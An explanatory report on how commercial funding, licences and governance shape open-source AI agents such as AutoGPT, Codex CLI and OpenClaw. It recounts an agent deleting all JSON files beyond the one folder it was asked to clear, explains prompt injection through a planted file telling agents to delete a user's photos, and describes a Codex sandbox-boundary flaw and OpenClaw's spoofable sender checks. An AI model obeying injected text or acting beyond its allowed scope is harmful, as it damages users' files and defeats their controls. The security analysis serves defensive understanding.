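# How commercial funding shapes open-source development and safety of AI agents

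## Open-source AI agents and who pays for them

An AI agent is software that lets a language model choose and carry out actions, such as running code or sending email, to achieve a goal. When a user wants to tidy a hard disk, a chatbot gives advice, while an agent with the right permissions will delete the files itself. Many widely used agents are open source, which means their developers release the code under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it.

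Such programs first drew wide attention in the spring of 2023. On 30 March Toran Bruce Richards, a developer in Edinburgh, uploaded Auto-GPT, which ran OpenAI's GPT-4 model repeatedly to pursue a goal the user typed in. Yohei Nakajima, an investor in Seattle, released a simpler program called BabyAGI around the same time. Kahn (2023) reported in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* that both were free to download, although OpenAI charged the user for each call the software made to the model.

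Some of the people who write and maintain open-source AI agents work unpaid. Others get money from investors, employers, foundations or public funders, each with its own reasons for paying. People disagree about how far those reasons shape the code, the licence and the developers' attention to safety.

### The agent loop

Codex CLI, a programming agent from OpenAI that runs on the user's own computer, is a good example because its code is public. When a user tells it to delete the files in a folder called "old drafts", the software puts that request into a longer text, called the prompt, and sends it to the model. The prompt also lists the tools the model may use, including one that runs commands on the computer, names the folders where the agent may write, and sets out when the agent must ask permission.

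The model returns text, which may be a message for the user, ending the work, or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that the software then runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The prompt now contains the file names, so the model can request a second command that deletes the files. The loop repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool, and one instruction from the user can lead to hundreds of rounds.

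The model cannot delete anything by itself. As the programmer Simon Willison describes, the software around it, which developers call the harness, finds the request in the model's text and executes it. The harness can therefore check a request before acting on it. *The Codex CLI Agent Loop Explained* (Vaughan, 2026) lists three settings for that check in Codex. By default, the agent can read and edit files and run commands inside the working folder without asking, but needs the user's approval for anything beyond it. A read-only setting lets it only look at files, while "full access" removes the limits. Codex also has a sandbox, a closed-off environment that is supposed to block forbidden file changes and network connections whatever the model requests. The sandbox covers only Codex's own command tool. Bolin notes that tools a user adds from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

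The open part of an open-source agent is the harness, which includes the loop, the tool definitions, the approval rules, the sandbox and often the standing instructions to the model. The model itself is usually closed. It runs on the servers of a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and the harness reaches it over a metered connection. The 2025 AI Agent Index documented 30 prominent agents and found that almost all depended on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. It also classed 23 of the 30 as fully closed products. Users of an open harness can often switch models, and Codex works with any server that offers the same interface. But a volunteer who maintains a harness can only change what the model can access, while making the model itself harder to fool is up to the company that trains it.

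### Reliability, safety and security

Reliability is how consistently an agent completes the task it was given. If a user tells an agent to empty a folder of old drafts on twenty occasions and it does so on nineteen, it is fairly reliable. But that figure doesn't include anything else the agent did. One of the nineteen successes might be an occasion when the agent also emptied the next folder, which held the current drafts, and lost a month of the user's work.

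Safety is how well an agent avoids causing harm, whether through its own errors or through misuse. An agent that stops to ask about every doubtful file might finish fewer jobs than one that doesn't, but still be safer.

Security is the part of safety that concerns attackers. If one of the old drafts came from a stranger, it could contain a line telling any agent that opens it to delete the user's photographs too. An agent that complies has fallen for a prompt injection, which is text in a web page, message or file that an agent wrongly obeys as an instruction. This can happen because the loop puts whatever a tool returns into the same prompt as the user's goal, and the model has to work out which words it should obey.

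### Five ways to pay for a project

Nobody pays volunteers for their work as such, and they decide what to build. Nakajima had been experimenting with the idea of a company run entirely by GPT-4, and was surprised when other developers started to run his code. *Open Source at a Crossroads* (Kula, Reid and Treude, 2025) points out that most open-source libraries, the reusable components programmers use to build software, depend on volunteers. Donations bring in a little money, as do bounties, which are rewards for a specific job such as fixing a flaw. Donors expect little more than that the project continues, while whoever posts a bounty expects that one job to be done. Volunteers can also run out of money or patience. The maintainer of polyfill, a library embedded in more than 100,000 websites, could not afford to continue. Another company bought the web domain and the GitHub account, and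 malware then reached mobile devices through the sites that used the library.

Venture investors give a company money in exchange for a share of it. They expect most of their investments to disappoint and need a few to grow very large, so they look for fast growth in users, then revenue, and eventually a sale of the company or a stock-market listing. The founders choose the features, but investors usually sit on the board and can press them or, in some companies, replace them. Auto-GPT's founder later raised venture funding. Such funding can far exceed donations. Kahn reported that by April 2023 the startup Adept AI had raised $415 million to build a commercial assistant.

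A company can also pay its own employees to write open-source code, as OpenAI does with Codex CLI. Managers set the direction, even where outsiders can suggest changes. The company usually hopes the free program will attract customers to something it sells, which for OpenAI is access to its models. The benefit can also be less direct. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as explaining that wider use of Llama, the company's free family of models, would help improve it. Although Llama is a model rather than an agent, the same reasoning applies to agents.

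A foundation is a non-profit body that holds a project's name and assets and collects money for it, mostly from companies that depend on the software. These sponsors want the project to survive and want assurance that no competitor can take it over. The core developers or a committee usually keep control of technical decisions. For example, the Eclipse Foundation's *Organising Your Eclipse Open Source Project Team* defines the roles in a project but lets each team determine its own leadership and how it makes decisions. How independent a project is under a foundation depends on where the money comes from. According to Kula and colleagues, the foundation behind the MariaDB database gets significant funding from MariaDB Corporation, a company whose staff do much of the development.

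Governments and charities give grants for a specified piece of work over a fixed period. Recipients decide how to do the work within the plan they proposed, and the funder expects results and a report but takes no financial stake. Funders can also provide resources instead of money. For example, the French government subsidised time on the Jean-Zay supercomputer for BigScience, a project in which more than 1,000 people built BLOOM, an open language model. The drawback of grants is that software still needs repairs after the funding ends.

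Few projects stay in one of these categories. A volunteer's experiment can attract investors, and an employer can hand a program over to a foundation. OpenClaw, a personal agent, began as one developer's private project and moved towards a foundation of its own.

### Earning money from free code

Since anyone may copy open-source code, a company that builds its business on it has to charge for something else. One option is the open-core model, in which the company offers a free open-source edition and sells extra features or hosting. Oracle, for example, gives away the MySQL database under an open licence but reserves its monitoring and backup tools for paying customers. The company decides what to include in the free edition and can change that later.

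With a hosted service, the company runs the software on its own servers, and customers pay a subscription to avoid installing and updating it themselves. But a large cloud provider can compete by taking the same free code and selling the same service, perhaps more cheaply.

Source-available licences are a defence against this. They let anyone read the code but restrict some uses, usually competing with the vendor. Under the Business Source License, some uses require a paid licence, and each version becomes open source after at most four years. The Server Side Public License, which the database company MongoDB introduced in 2018, instead requires a firm that offers the software as a service to also publish the code of the systems around it. The Open Source Initiative, the body that approves open-source licences, does not accept the Server Side Public License as open source.

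True open-source licences also vary in what they require. Permissive ones such as the MIT License impose few conditions, whereas the GNU General Public License requires anyone who distributes a modified version to release it on the same terms.

In a single-vendor project, one company holds the rights to the code and can change the licence by itself, but it cannot take back what it has already released. When HashiCorp moved its infrastructure program Terraform from an open licence to the Business Source License, other developers created a fork, an independent continuation of the open code, called OpenTofu. The Linux Foundation now manages OpenTofu.

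### Who can change the code

Anyone can change their own copy of an open-source agent, but only the core developers, or maintainers, can accept changes to the official version that most users download and publish new releases of it. On GitHub, the website where many of these projects keep their code, administrators control who gets that access. When a company runs the project, the administrators are normally the company's employees.

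A contributor writes a change and submits it. A core developer then reviews it and merges it into the official code, asks for improvements, or rejects it. In practice, the titles are used more loosely. Open Source Guides' *Understanding governance for your growing project* leaves their meaning to each project and notes that in some projects only maintainers have the right to commit code. The titles also don't show who is paid, since a core developer may be a volunteer and a contributor may be employed by a large company.

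Outside researchers are academics, security firms or individuals who study a project without belonging to it. They can read the code, run the agent on their own machines, try to break it and publish what they find. They cannot change the official version themselves, so a core developer has to accept any fix they write.

### From a flaw to an update

In 2025 Tzanko Matev, of the software project Codetracer, reported a flaw in Codex CLI that closely resembled the example in the old drafts. The sandbox was supposed to confine the agent's changes to the folder where the user had started the session. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025), an entry in the company's public database of flaws, the software could instead treat a folder named by the model as the boundary. By naming a different folder, the model could write files and run commands wherever the program itself had permission. The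 flaw did not affect the block on network access.

Someone who finds a flaw like this could post it online immediately, but attackers would then read about it on the same day as the developers. The usual alternative is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately and it is published after the developer has had time to fix it. Many projects accept such reports through a GitHub form, which by default asks for a summary, the details, a demonstration that the attack works and a description of the possible damage. The maintainers can accept the report, ask questions or reject it. An accepted report becomes a draft advisory hidden from the public. The reporter can start on a fix in a private copy of the code, but only a maintainer can merge it into the official version, according to GitHub's *Privately reporting a security vulnerability*. GitHub's *Coordinated disclosure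 of security vulnerabilities* describes going public as acceptable when maintainers fail to respond or ask for too long a delay.

OpenAI's fix, released in version 0.39.0, made the software take its boundary from the folder where the user had started. An advisory listed the affected versions, 0.2.0 to 0.38.0, and included thanks to Matev and an instruction to update immediately. GitLab's entry is dated 19 September 2025. Three days later, the flaw appeared in the vulnerability database of NIST, the American standards agency. NIST's *CVE-2025-59532 Detail* lists a severity score of 8.6 out of 10 from GitHub. The CVE number in these titles is a public identifier that lets people confirm they are discussing the same flaw.

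Developers should release the fix before the advisory or together with it. Otherwise, as GitHub's *Repository security advisories* warns, users get an alert with no safe version to move to. Waiting for a fix can delay public disclosure for a long time. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex Improper Neutralization of Control Sequences Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), which concerns a different flaw in Codex, records a report on 2 June 2026 and joint publication on 10 September, 100 days later.

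After an advisory is published, GitHub reviews it and may send automatic alerts to projects that include the affected software, a step that can take up to 72 hours. One privately reported flaw in JSON5, a small, widely used library for reading data files, set off more than 11 million alerts, according to GitHub's *Private vulnerability reporting now generally available* (2023). These alerts go to the developers of projects that include the software. Someone who has only installed an agent on a laptop still has the flaw until they notice the new version and install it.

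## Four views on whether commercial money makes agents safer

Some developers and companies think commercial money makes open-source agents safer, because customers will only pay for agents they trust. Critics think the same money draws developers towards new features and lets closed products absorb what volunteers build. Others rely mainly on outside researchers for safety, and still others care less about how much money there is than about who controls it. Few of these people are responding to one another, and several hold more than one of these views.

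### Customers pay only for agents they trust

The Auto-GPT developers made this case six months after the program took off, in *The Future of Work* (Richards, Naihin and van der Leer, 2023), a talk at the AI Engineer Summit in San Francisco. They promised an agent that would fill in a spreadsheet of sales leads or clear an inbox on request. Silen Naihin, one of the company's first engineers, then explained how such an agent can do harm. A website can expose it to a prompt injection, or the agent can make a mistake on a legitimate task. He showed a post about an open-source agent that deleted every JSON data file on a user's laptop when asked to delete those in one folder.

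Naihin's concern was partly commercial. In the transcript of *The Future of Work*, he says that developers must solve these problems for agents to be "commercially viable and trusted", and he rejects even a 99% success rate, since one wrong email could lose a contract. The argument's first premise is that businesses won't hand their email and files to an agent they don't trust. Red Hat, which sells open-source systems to businesses, wrote in 2026 that runtime security (protection while the agent is working) is "non-negotiable for enterprise adoption". Some buyers do appear to hold back. Mahmood (2026), in *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, says many institutions, especially in the US government, are slow to deploy agents because of security worries that he considers legitimate.

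The second premise is that trust takes skilled labour, which investment can pay for. Auto-GPT's early volunteers submitted a proposed change every two hours, and the team had no good way to tell which ones were improvements. Testing them took time and money, so the developers built a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that shows whether a new version does better than the last. In a talk at a conference run by AI Engineer, they announced a $12 million investment from Redpoint Ventures, which they planned to spend on a larger team. According to AI Engineer, the venture-backed company hired most of the project's maintainers. Red Hat has also assigned paid engineers to OpenClaw, led by Sally O'Malley, one of its core developers. If customers insist on safety and investors pay the people who can provide it, a funded project should be safer than it would be without funding.

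The AutoGPT team didn't link commercial money to safety as directly. They mentioned a safety paper in progress, but they didn't say how many of the new staff would work on safety, and their benchmark measured how often agents finished a task.

The first premise also has a problem, because many buyers aren't waiting. *AI agents race ahead of governance, security & trust* (Knowles, 2026) reported a survey by the consulting firm Deloitte in which only 21% of organisations had robust oversight of their agents, even as adoption sped up. Both reports can be true, since a government department may hesitate while a retailer goes ahead. But the argument works only if the cautious customers are the ones a project needs. Mahmood wants the government to promote security standards and publish guidance, so he doesn't seem to expect buyers' caution to be enough.

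### Commercial goals pull developers elsewhere

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, thinks commercial pressure explains much of what is wrong with agents. In a July 2025 interview, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Delegated decisions, amplified risks* (2025), she argued that large AI systems cost so much to build and run that their makers are unprofitable even with billions in revenue. She said these companies therefore need a product people will pay for, and called agents "in part, a marketing play", a new name for chatbots and assistants.

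Companies sell agents on the promise that the user won't have to do the task. An agent that books a restaurant for a group of friends needs access to the user's calendar, credit card, browser, contacts and messages. Each additional task requires more access, which increases the damage an attacker or a mistake could do. So a company that competes on how much its agent can do has a reason to expand the agent's powers before anyone has made them safe.

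The AutoGPT team accepted part of this. Naihin told his audience that agents able to do what humans do will need root access, which is permission to change anything on a computer. He took this as a reason to work on safety. Whittaker, who has an obvious stake in the matter, argues that such access breaks the protection that apps such as Signal give their users. When the interviewer, Kenneth Cukier, asked whether she objected to the whole idea of agents or to how companies were building them, she settled on "an implementation concern". Her answer implies that a safe commercial agent is possible, though companies in a hurry are unlikely to build one.

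Other critics ask who benefits from the work that volunteers give away. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position: If open source is to win, it must go public*, argue that companies with closed models can take the tests, tools, datasets and training techniques that open-source contributors publish, and that much of the value ends up with them. Their main example is the coding agent:

1. The cheapest way to use a leading model heavily is a monthly subscription from the company that trained it, but the subscription works only inside the company's own closed harness.
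2. Open harnesses such as OpenCode and OpenHands have to use metered access to the same models, which costs several times as much.
3. Many open-source developers therefore write their free code inside the closed product.
4. That product captures their prompts, corrections and error messages, and which results they accepted. Such records are valuable for training the next model.

A volunteer can thus improve a closed agent while paying to use it, and has no clear way to get the data deleted. Tan and colleagues call this "implicit data labour".

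Tan and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by David Gray Widder and co-authors for the wider claim that contributors who believe they are building shared infrastructure may be helping to concentrate power. Widder, Sarah West and Whittaker had made a similar argument in a 2023 working paper. Open Future's *Open Source, AI and the Paradox of Open* (2023) quotes their charge that openness "often enables systemic exploitation of developers' and creators' labor". Open Future, a think tank that favours shared digital resources, agrees with them about the danger of corporate capture. But it insists that any alternative to the big technology companies must be open, and that governments should pay for the computing power.

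Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, takes a milder view of the same situation. He reports the criticism from Widder and colleagues that companies claim openness to look more ethical than they are, and he is also critical of the leading firms' power. But he expects the rivalry between these firms to benefit others too, because even a partly open model lets smaller firms learn the technology and cut their costs.

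Widder and colleagues, Open Future and Foster mainly discuss models, which take enormous computing power to train. A harness can run on a laptop, so a volunteer can build one without a wealthy funder. The argument still applies to agents because almost all of them depend on a few companies' models, as the AI Agent Index found.

It is less obvious that capture makes agents more dangerous, because a closed company that learns from volunteers' corrections may well build a safer agent. Tan and colleagues worry mostly about access and power, but they note that open models have trouble improving from their failures when separate companies hold the records of those failures. They also concede that safety work on models needs "sustained investment that volunteer communities and underfunded organizations cannot reliably provide", though they would rather the investment came from the public.

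### Outsiders find what developers leave behind

A developer who adds a feature tests whether it works. People who trust outside researchers to make agents safer think that insiders rarely go on to try to make the feature do something else, as an attacker would, whoever funds the project.

OpenClaw users, for example, can list the people whose messages the agent should accept. For several messaging services, the software matched senders against this list by display name or username, even though someone else can adopt a display name or take over an abandoned username. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) found that the project's automated tests for Telegram checked that the agent accepted a message from a listed username, and the tests passed. The developers had counted this as a feature, and after the fix the same test checked that the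 agent blocked the message.

The repairs mostly consisted of deleting code. Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University conclude that the correct design "was available at the time of original development" and that developers passed it over for convenience or because they hadn't thought the threat through. If that is typical, more money for the same developers will mostly buy more features with the same kinds of flaws, and safety will depend on people who have no release to ship and who gain a reputation by finding those flaws.

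Whittaker is the clearest public advocate of giving such people access. She compares security researchers and hackers to the "white blood cells" of technology and wants companies to publish open implementations of agents for them to examine. This makes open source valuable for safety even if a project never receives a donation. She doesn't think outsiders are enough, and also wants companies to do slow, rigorous security engineering themselves, including proving mathematically that critical components behave as they should.

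Outsiders are also limited in practice because they depend on core developers to accept their fixes. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, says open source improves security because many people can look at the code, but warns of systemic vulnerabilities where essential software relies on unpaid labour. If a hundred researchers report flaws to one volunteer, many of those flaws could remain unfixed.

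### The route matters more than the sum

Red Hat and the OpenClaw project agree that engineers need to be paid, but they don't want one company to own the code. Red Hat notes that when a popular project has a single corporate backer, people fear the company will switch to a restrictive licence or move free features into a paid edition. HashiCorp switched Terraform to such a licence. A foundation can pay engineers with money from several companies, including competitors, without giving any of them the power to make such changes.

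OpenClaw announced such a foundation in July 2026. The project promised stable funding, pay for its maintainers and a permanent MIT licence, and named Linux, Apache and Mozilla as examples to follow. It hopes to become "the Switzerland of AI", a neutral platform that can run any company's model.

Neither body explains at length why neutrality should make an agent safer, but some reasons are easy to infer. Outside researchers can keep inspecting code that stays open. Companies that compete elsewhere can share the cost of securing software they all use, which none may want to pay for alone. And a foundation has no investors to satisfy, so its staff can spend a month fixing code without missing a growth target.

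Sponsors also have their own interests. Red Hat sells a platform on which businesses can run OpenClaw. OpenClaw's founder still makes the technical decisions while working for OpenAI, one of the foundation's major donors. Even if a sponsor cannot change the licence, it can decide which problems its own engineers work on.

A project can also draw on a shared fund while keeping its investors. According to *Toran Bruce Richards*, AutoGPT's page about its founder, AutoGPT joined GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund in August 2025, two years after the Redpoint investment. The project said it wanted better security policies, automation and collaboration. Venture money may have left security work undone, or a funded team may have had the staff to take part in the programme, but the dates alone don't show which.

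### The case for looking at design and speed instead

Suwansathit and colleagues explain OpenClaw's flaws without reference to funding. OpenClaw connects to fifteen messaging services through separate pieces of code called adapters. Developers wrote each adapter independently, with no common routine for checking who had sent a message. Thirteen security advisories record the same mistake of trusting a name that can change. The researchers blame this structure "rather than any particular developer oversight" and think one shared check, written and reviewed once, would have prevented all thirteen.

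The rest of the software works the same way. Each part of OpenClaw decides separately what to trust, so fixing one part doesn't stop an attack that combines weaknesses in several. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026), a study of security complaints on Reddit and GitHub, is consistent with this. It reports 521 instances of 59 types of weakness, found at the boundaries where the agent meets tools, outside content and networks rather than in isolated components. People post about what they notice, so the count is a poor guide to how common each weakness is. But the study does suggest that connecting a model to other systems creates security weaknesses of its own.

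OpenClaw also grew quickly, gaining more than 200,000 GitHub stars (roughly, bookmarks) within weeks of taking that name in January 2026. Suwansathit and colleagues point out that this made it a conspicuous target for researchers before it had a mature process for handling their reports. A project with few users might have just as many flaws but hardly any advisories.

Together, these points are a serious objection to any simple comparison of funded and unfunded projects. An agent that connects a model to many services, grows piece by piece and suddenly becomes popular would have these problems whoever paid for it. Someone who compared a famous venture-backed agent with an obscure volunteer one could easily mistake the effects of fame for the effects of money.

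However, money may itself influence design and speed. Investors want rapid growth, but a salary can also give someone time to write the shared security check. Suwansathit and colleagues describe their recommendation as organisational. They say the project should require every new adapter to meet common security rules, which somebody has to write and enforce. Yet OpenClaw's surge began while one developer was still running the project from his home in Austria, so users can evidently create a rush without pressure from investors.

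### Where the views meet and where they part

These views are compatible in many respects. Red Hat believes that business customers demand security and that a foundation should hold the code. Whittaker criticises the industry's commercial motives and wants outsiders to inspect its products. Tan and colleagues accept that safety costs money but object to where the money now comes from. Someone could consistently believe that investment pays for good engineers but also pushes them towards new features, that researchers catch some of what those engineers miss, and that a foundation keeps the code available to everyone. Even if the explanation from design is right, money could help with a redesign.

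The disagreements are mostly about how large each effect is and what causes it. They come down to five questions.

**What does investment change?** AutoGPT hired maintainers after investors backed it, apparently as a direct result of the money. But the project already had 150,000 stars and more than 460 contributors when it announced the investment. Popularity attracts investors as well as users, customers and attackers, so a change that follows a funding round may have started earlier. Studies that count how often companies restrict their licences after raising money have the same problem.

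Naihin treated reliability and safety as nearly the same problem. They nearly are in the case of the deleted JSON files, where the user wanted one folder emptied and the agent deleted more than that. But OpenClaw's username check reliably did what its developers intended and was still unsafe. If most harm resembles the JSON example, paying customers will push developers to make agents safer. If most of it resembles the username check, customers may be satisfied with an agent that a stranger can command.

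The people who find flaws could easily be different from those who repair them. Evidence that outsiders report most flaws would support Whittaker's case for open inspection, but it would not show that a project can do without paid maintainers. Judging that would also require knowing who wrote the fixes, who merged them and how long users waited.

**Does a lack of money explain insecurity?** Tan and colleagues and the AI Now Institute both see danger in relying on volunteers. Suwansathit and colleagues describe mistakes that developers could have avoided by using existing documentation and could fix without new security technology. Lack of pay is a weak explanation for why developers checked the wrong field, but a better one for why nobody had time to review fifteen adapters together.

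**Does sponsorship do better than investment?** Supporters of foundations have a clear argument about licences, because a company cannot close code it doesn't own. Their argument about safety needs more evidence. A fair test would compare projects of similar design and popularity, and would consider who employs the core developers and what those employers sell, as well as each project's legal form.

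## What venture funding changes in an open-source agent project

A venture fund has to repay its investors with a profit within a fixed period. *Why Memory Components Fail* (Dmitrenko, 2026) gives the usual cycle as five to seven years, while data infrastructure such as databases has to last for decades. An open-source project that takes venture money therefore takes on a growth target and a deadline for meeting it.

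### How an investment becomes a roadmap

In a hypothetical case, a company that develops an open-source agent sells 20% of its shares to a venture fund for $12 million, which values the whole company at $60 million. The fund hopes to make ten times its money, so its stake must one day be worth $120 million and the company $600 million.

The fund looks for a tenfold return because most of its investments will disappoint. Suppose it puts $12 million into each of ten companies. Six fail and return nothing, three return exactly what the fund paid, and one makes the tenfold return. The fund has spent $120 million and gets back $156 million, a gain of less than 4% a year over seven years. One big success in ten is therefore barely enough, and the fund has little use for a company that only hopes to cover its costs.

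A $600 million valuation probably won't be enough either, because the company will issue more shares when it needs more money. If two later rounds each give new investors 20% of the company, the first fund's share shrinks from 20% to 16% and then to 12.8%. The company then has to be worth about $940 million for that share to be worth $120 million.

Buyers often value young software companies at a multiple of their annual revenue. Assuming a multiple of ten, a $600 million company needs $60 million in annual sales, or $94 million after the two later rounds. If it sells $1 million in its first year, it has to nearly double its sales every year for six years to reach $60 million. At a multiple of five, it would need twice the sales.

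The free code brings in no money, so the company needs a paid product, such as hosting or extra features. It hires people to build and sell that product, and their work fills the development plan. A volunteer who runs the agent at home might want a simpler installer, but a company with seven years to reach $60 million will probably build the billing system first.

This pressure could help or hurt safety work. A business may pay for a log of everything its agents did, or for control over which employees can use them. Fixing the free edition earns nothing directly, although a company that leaves a serious flaw unfixed may lose paying customers as well.

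In Dmitrenko's account, the company either earns enough from its hosted service or business edition to satisfy investors, or it gives away less to protect that income. He finds that companies adopting the best-known restrictive licences between 2018 and 2024 always blamed competition from cloud providers.

### AutoGPT's route from volunteers to subscriptions

In its first six months, Auto-GPT drew thousands of proposed changes and problem reports, and an online community of 47,000 people. *Case study* (2024), by the British open-technology industry body OpenUK, dates the founding of the company behind Auto-GPT to July 2023, about four months after Toran Bruce Richards released the program.

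When Richards and colleagues announced the $12 million from Redpoint that October, they said the investor's commitment to keeping the project open source had influenced their choice. In an interview, OpenUK's *A Fireside Chat* (2024), Richards said he had considered several sources of money and chosen Redpoint partly for its history with open source. He also said he had made the code public because he thought a large corporation would have kept such an agent to itself and used it to replace well-paid workers.

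In October 2023, the company planned to build the world's best open-source generalist agent. Eleven months later, it launched the AutoGPT Platform, where users build an agent by connecting blocks that each perform one action, such as searching the web or sending a question to a language model. The original program had chosen its own steps towards whatever goal the user typed in. Richards (2024), in *Introducing the AutoGPT Platform*, promised predictable results and addressed marketers, teachers and small-business owners as well as programmers.

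By the end of 2024 the company had eight full-time employees and seven part-time contractors, according to OpenUK. Release notes from 2025 show some of their work. Version 0.5.0 of AutoGPT's platform added an introduction for new users, a better library of agents, a display of what each run cost, and a way to stop a running agent. Version 0.6.9 changed the marketplace, where users can find ready-made agents, and added alerts for late runs and a way for interrupted agents to continue. Most of these features would help a company sell a hosted service. But a stop button also makes an agent safer, so developers following a commercial roadmap don't necessarily neglect safety.

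The hosted service began as a closed test with a waiting list. In 2026 AutoGPT charges $50 a month for its Pro plan and $320 for Max, which allows 8.5 times as much use. The subscription covers chatting with the agents, which the company now markets as a team of "AI experts" for sales, research and office work. Customers pay for scheduled workflows with prepaid credit instead, so the company earns more when they leave more work to their agents, although they can cap each agent's spending. At $50 a month, the company in the invented example would need 100,000 subscribers to reach $60 million a year.

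Users can still run the platform on their own computers if they pay for the machine and the language model. That edition lacks some conveniences, such as ready-made accounts with outside services, and its users cannot publish agents in the company's marketplace. But according to AutoGPT's feature list, every edition it currently offers includes "human-in-the-loop approvals", which make an agent wait for a person's consent, so users do not have to pay the company for that safeguard. The company plans to sell "security and compliance options" and administrator controls in a Team plan, which was still marked "coming soon" when it published these prices.

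The funding's effect on the product is harder to establish than its effect on hiring. The developers may have moved to connected blocks because investors wanted something businesses would buy, because the original design didn't work well enough, or, quite plausibly, for both reasons.

### Which parts of AutoGPT are open source

Before the platform existed, AutoGPT's repository carried an MIT badge for the whole project. A later version of AutoGPT's README, the introductory file in the repository, divides the code by folder:

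| Part of the repository | Licence | Open source? |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, now called AutoGPT Classic | MIT | Yes |
| Forge, a toolkit for building agents | MIT | Yes |
| agbenchmark, the set of tests | MIT | Yes |
| Classic's graphical interface | MIT | Yes |
| Everything in the `autogpt_platform` folder | PolyForm Shield | No, source-available |

PolyForm Shield lets people use and change the code unless they compete with the company's products. For example, Richards says a business may use an AutoGPT agent behind the scenes of its own website or to prepare a report for a client. It may not sell outsiders direct access to the platform, or put a new interface on AutoGPT and offer the result as a rival product. The license thus protects AutoGPT against the same kind of competition that database companies complained about.

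The company is inconsistent about this distinction. It correctly describes two licences in AutoGPT's documentation, but calls the self-hosted platform "open source" in its price list. Richards and the documentation both say that most of the repository remains under the MIT License. That may be true, but the product the company now develops and sells is in the part under the other licence.

OpenUK calls the arrangement "open core" and says it keeps the core of AutoGPT truly open source. The term fits only loosely, because in a typical open-core business, paid features extend a free program that the company continues to develop. AutoGPT Classic is more like a predecessor, because the platform works differently and has its own server and interface.

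PolyForm Shield makes the AutoGPT platform more open than it would be if the code were secret, but less open than it would be under the MIT License. Richards argues that a viable business would normally keep its server and marketplace code secret, and according to the documentation, the arrangement allowed the company to share "previously closed-source components". Under PolyForm Shield, a researcher can read the server code and test it at home. If the company were slow to fix a flaw, users could repair their own copies, but a competitor could not open a repaired hosted service to the public, which the MIT License would allow.

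Determinist Ltd, which trades as AutoGPT, can also change the platform's licence without asking contributors again. Anyone who submits a change to the platform's folder agrees to the company's *Contributor License Agreement*. Contributors keep the rights to their own work but allow Determinist to release it on any terms, including proprietary ones. Determinist alone decides which changes go in. The platform is therefore a single-vendor project even when volunteers help to write it.

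The older code remains available under the MIT License, which lets anyone copy and continue it but doesn't provide anyone to maintain it. Textualization's *AutoGPT-Classic* is a fork of that code. According to its introduction, the new AutoGPT's licence is "proprietary" and the fork receives no security updates.

### What other agent companies give away and sell

Reworkd tried a similar business with far less money. Its program AgentGPT, also from 2023, let people type a goal into a web page and watch an agent pursue it. The investor database Parsers VC lists $1.25 million in funding from July 2023, about a tenth of AutoGPT's round. IBM describes a free version and a hosted service with paid tiers. According to *tinyagents vs agentgpt*, a sales page from the competitor TinyCommand, AgentGPT's code was under the GNU General Public License and its repository became read-only on 28 January 2026.

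AgentGPT's users kept every legal right to the code but apparently lost its maintainers. AutoGPT's new product has a more restrictive licence, but the company is still updating it. A user worried about security might reasonably prefer the restricted but maintained product. However, two companies are too few to show that larger investments lead to longer maintenance, and investors may have given AutoGPT more because it already looked likelier to last.

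Other companies also sell hosting and reserve some controls for organisations. Sim, whose agent platform competes with AutoGPT, charges $25 or $100 per user per month. It negotiates prices with large customers that want support, help with deployment or "governance", which generally means control over what agents and employees may do. These prices come from Sim's marketing article *best ai agent platforms for enterprise teams 2026*, which also describes its rival n8n. Users can inspect n8n's code and run it themselves, but its licence restricts some commercial uses. The company behind n8n charges by the number of complete workflow runs.

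CrewAI, a programming framework for teams of agents, also has a commercial platform, as AutoGPT notes in a comparison with its own product. These companies differ in how much code they give away, but they all need to give some users a reason to pay. AutoGPT's planned Team plan and Sim's top plan suggest that both companies expect organisations to pay for security and oversight controls. Neither price list shows how well those controls work, or how much effort the companies put into protecting people on the free edition.

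### Licence changes and lost features in 105 projects

Dmitrenko, an independent researcher in Moscow, looked for a wider pattern. He collected 105 open-source projects, mostly databases, search engines and other infrastructure for storing or moving data, along with some AI tools. He then recorded what happened to them between January 2018 and May 2026. His definition of an adverse event covers five situations:

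- The owner replaces an open-source licence with a source-available one.
- The owner removes features from the open edition in favour of a commercial product.
- The owner gives up the open edition.
- The repository becomes an archive and nobody maintains a successor.
- Another company buys the project and narrows the open part within eighteen months.

Forks, later reversals and unsuccessful attempts don't count as additional events. By this definition, 25 of the 105 projects had at least one adverse event, and there were 29 events in total. Sixteen were licence changes, so someone who watched only the licence would miss nearly half of the events.

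One of the others affected agents directly. Mem0 gives agents long-term memory, so an assistant can remember in June what a user told it in March. Its open edition could store memories in a graph database, which records connections, such as who works for whom. On 16 April 2026, version 3 removed that option from the open edition, and the tools for viewing graphs moved to Mem0's hosted service. The open code stayed under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

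A team that relied on the feature could stay on version 2, move to version 3 and lose the graph, or become a customer of the hosted service. Staying on version 2 is also a security risk, because developers tend to stop fixing old versions. Dmitrenko doesn't establish why Mem0 made the change. The company announced the change in a guide to a new memory algorithm, so it may have had technical reasons as well as commercial ones.

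In Dmitrenko's main comparison, 23 of 50 venture-backed projects controlled by a single company had an adverse event (46%). Only one of 40 projects that belonged to a foundation and had no venture funding did (2.5%).

This comparison changes two things at once, because the groups differ in who controls the code as well as in who pays for it. Dmitrenko's totals make it possible to work out the other combinations:

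| Who controls the project | Venture money | Other funding |
|---|---|---|
| One company | 23 of 50 affected | 0 of 11 affected |
| A foundation | 1 of 3 affected | 1 of 40 affected |

The remaining project belongs to volunteers and had no adverse event. The figure of 0 of 11 comes from subtraction, using Dmitrenko's totals of 61 single-company projects and 23 affected.

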